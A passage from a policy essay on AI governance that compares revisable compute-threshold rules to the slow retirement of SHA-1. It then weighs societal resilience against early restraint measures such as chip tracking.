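Even after a replacement exists, people still have to stop using the old method, which can take years. In 2005 researchers showed that SHA-1, a function that software used to check signatures and files, was weaker than its designers had intended. A stronger family of functions was already available, but SHA-1 was still in use in 2017, when others carried out the first practical attack on it. NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it. Old methods that stay on the lists can also be dangerous, as the weak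 export keys were.

A legislature could make an AI threshold replaceable in the same way. The statute would set out the duties and leave the metric to a technical standard that an agency can revise. The agency would keep a second metric ready, such as research spending, that rests on a different assumption, and test it on real companies before it was needed. This would give the agency a great deal of power, which it might use to widen the law or, under pressure from industry, to make it ineffective. Parliament's right to object to delegated acts is one check on that power. The analogy with cryptography is also weaker on the technical side, because cryptographers can say fairly precisely what a method must withstand, while nobody has an agreed definition of what an AI metric should detect.

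### Resilience or early restraint

If nobody can tell which assumption will fail next, it may be better to spend less effort on predicting the failure and more on limiting the harm. Langan Riekhof and Lin support both forecasting and preparation, but they stress that forecasting isn't enough. They recommend that governments write and rehearse response plans, establish trusted channels for informing the public, and build teams of experts before a crisis. One of their examples, written in May 2026, was to start rehearsing for the day when quantum computers can decrypt old secrets.

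In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society more than its capabilities will. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and want institutions reformed to provide it.

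Resilience has an advantage when the rules depend on compute, because its defences work regardless of how much compute a model took to train, and nobody has to foresee the Transformer's successor. A company that screens orders for dangerous DNA stops the same order whether the model behind it took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP to train. Similarly, a repaired flaw in a hospital's software stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses.

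Barnett replies that some losses can't be repaired afterwards. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Developers make many copies during training, and the parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Even a developer that deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival government. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to watch everyone who might run it, which is far harder than watching the few who could have trained it. He therefore favors acting early, with measures such as chip tracking that he considers cheap today.

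His argument is about keeping an option open, so it requires that such models be reasonably likely, not necessarily certain, and that defences wouldn't be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted this approach in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that trying to prevent the spread of AI concentrates it in a few companies and makes society more fragile. A defender who can't get a strong model is worse off if an attacker gets one anyway.

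The slow pace of organisations is less reassuring in the case that worries Barnett most. A hospital may take ten years to adopt AI, but a person who wants to misuse a model can act without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Organisations' slowness also delays defenders, as the long retirement of the SHA-1 hash function suggests. Still, if a method needed hardly any chips, resilience would be most of the protection left.

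The two sides disagree most about restricting research, which has serious drawbacks from the first day. They disagree less about measures that help under either view, such as reports from developers on what their models can do, protection for whistleblowers, and a public record of incidents. Disagreement over chip tracking falls somewhere in between. Tracking is much less burdensome than a ban on research and preserves later options, but it also creates a surveillance system that a government might not want to give up.
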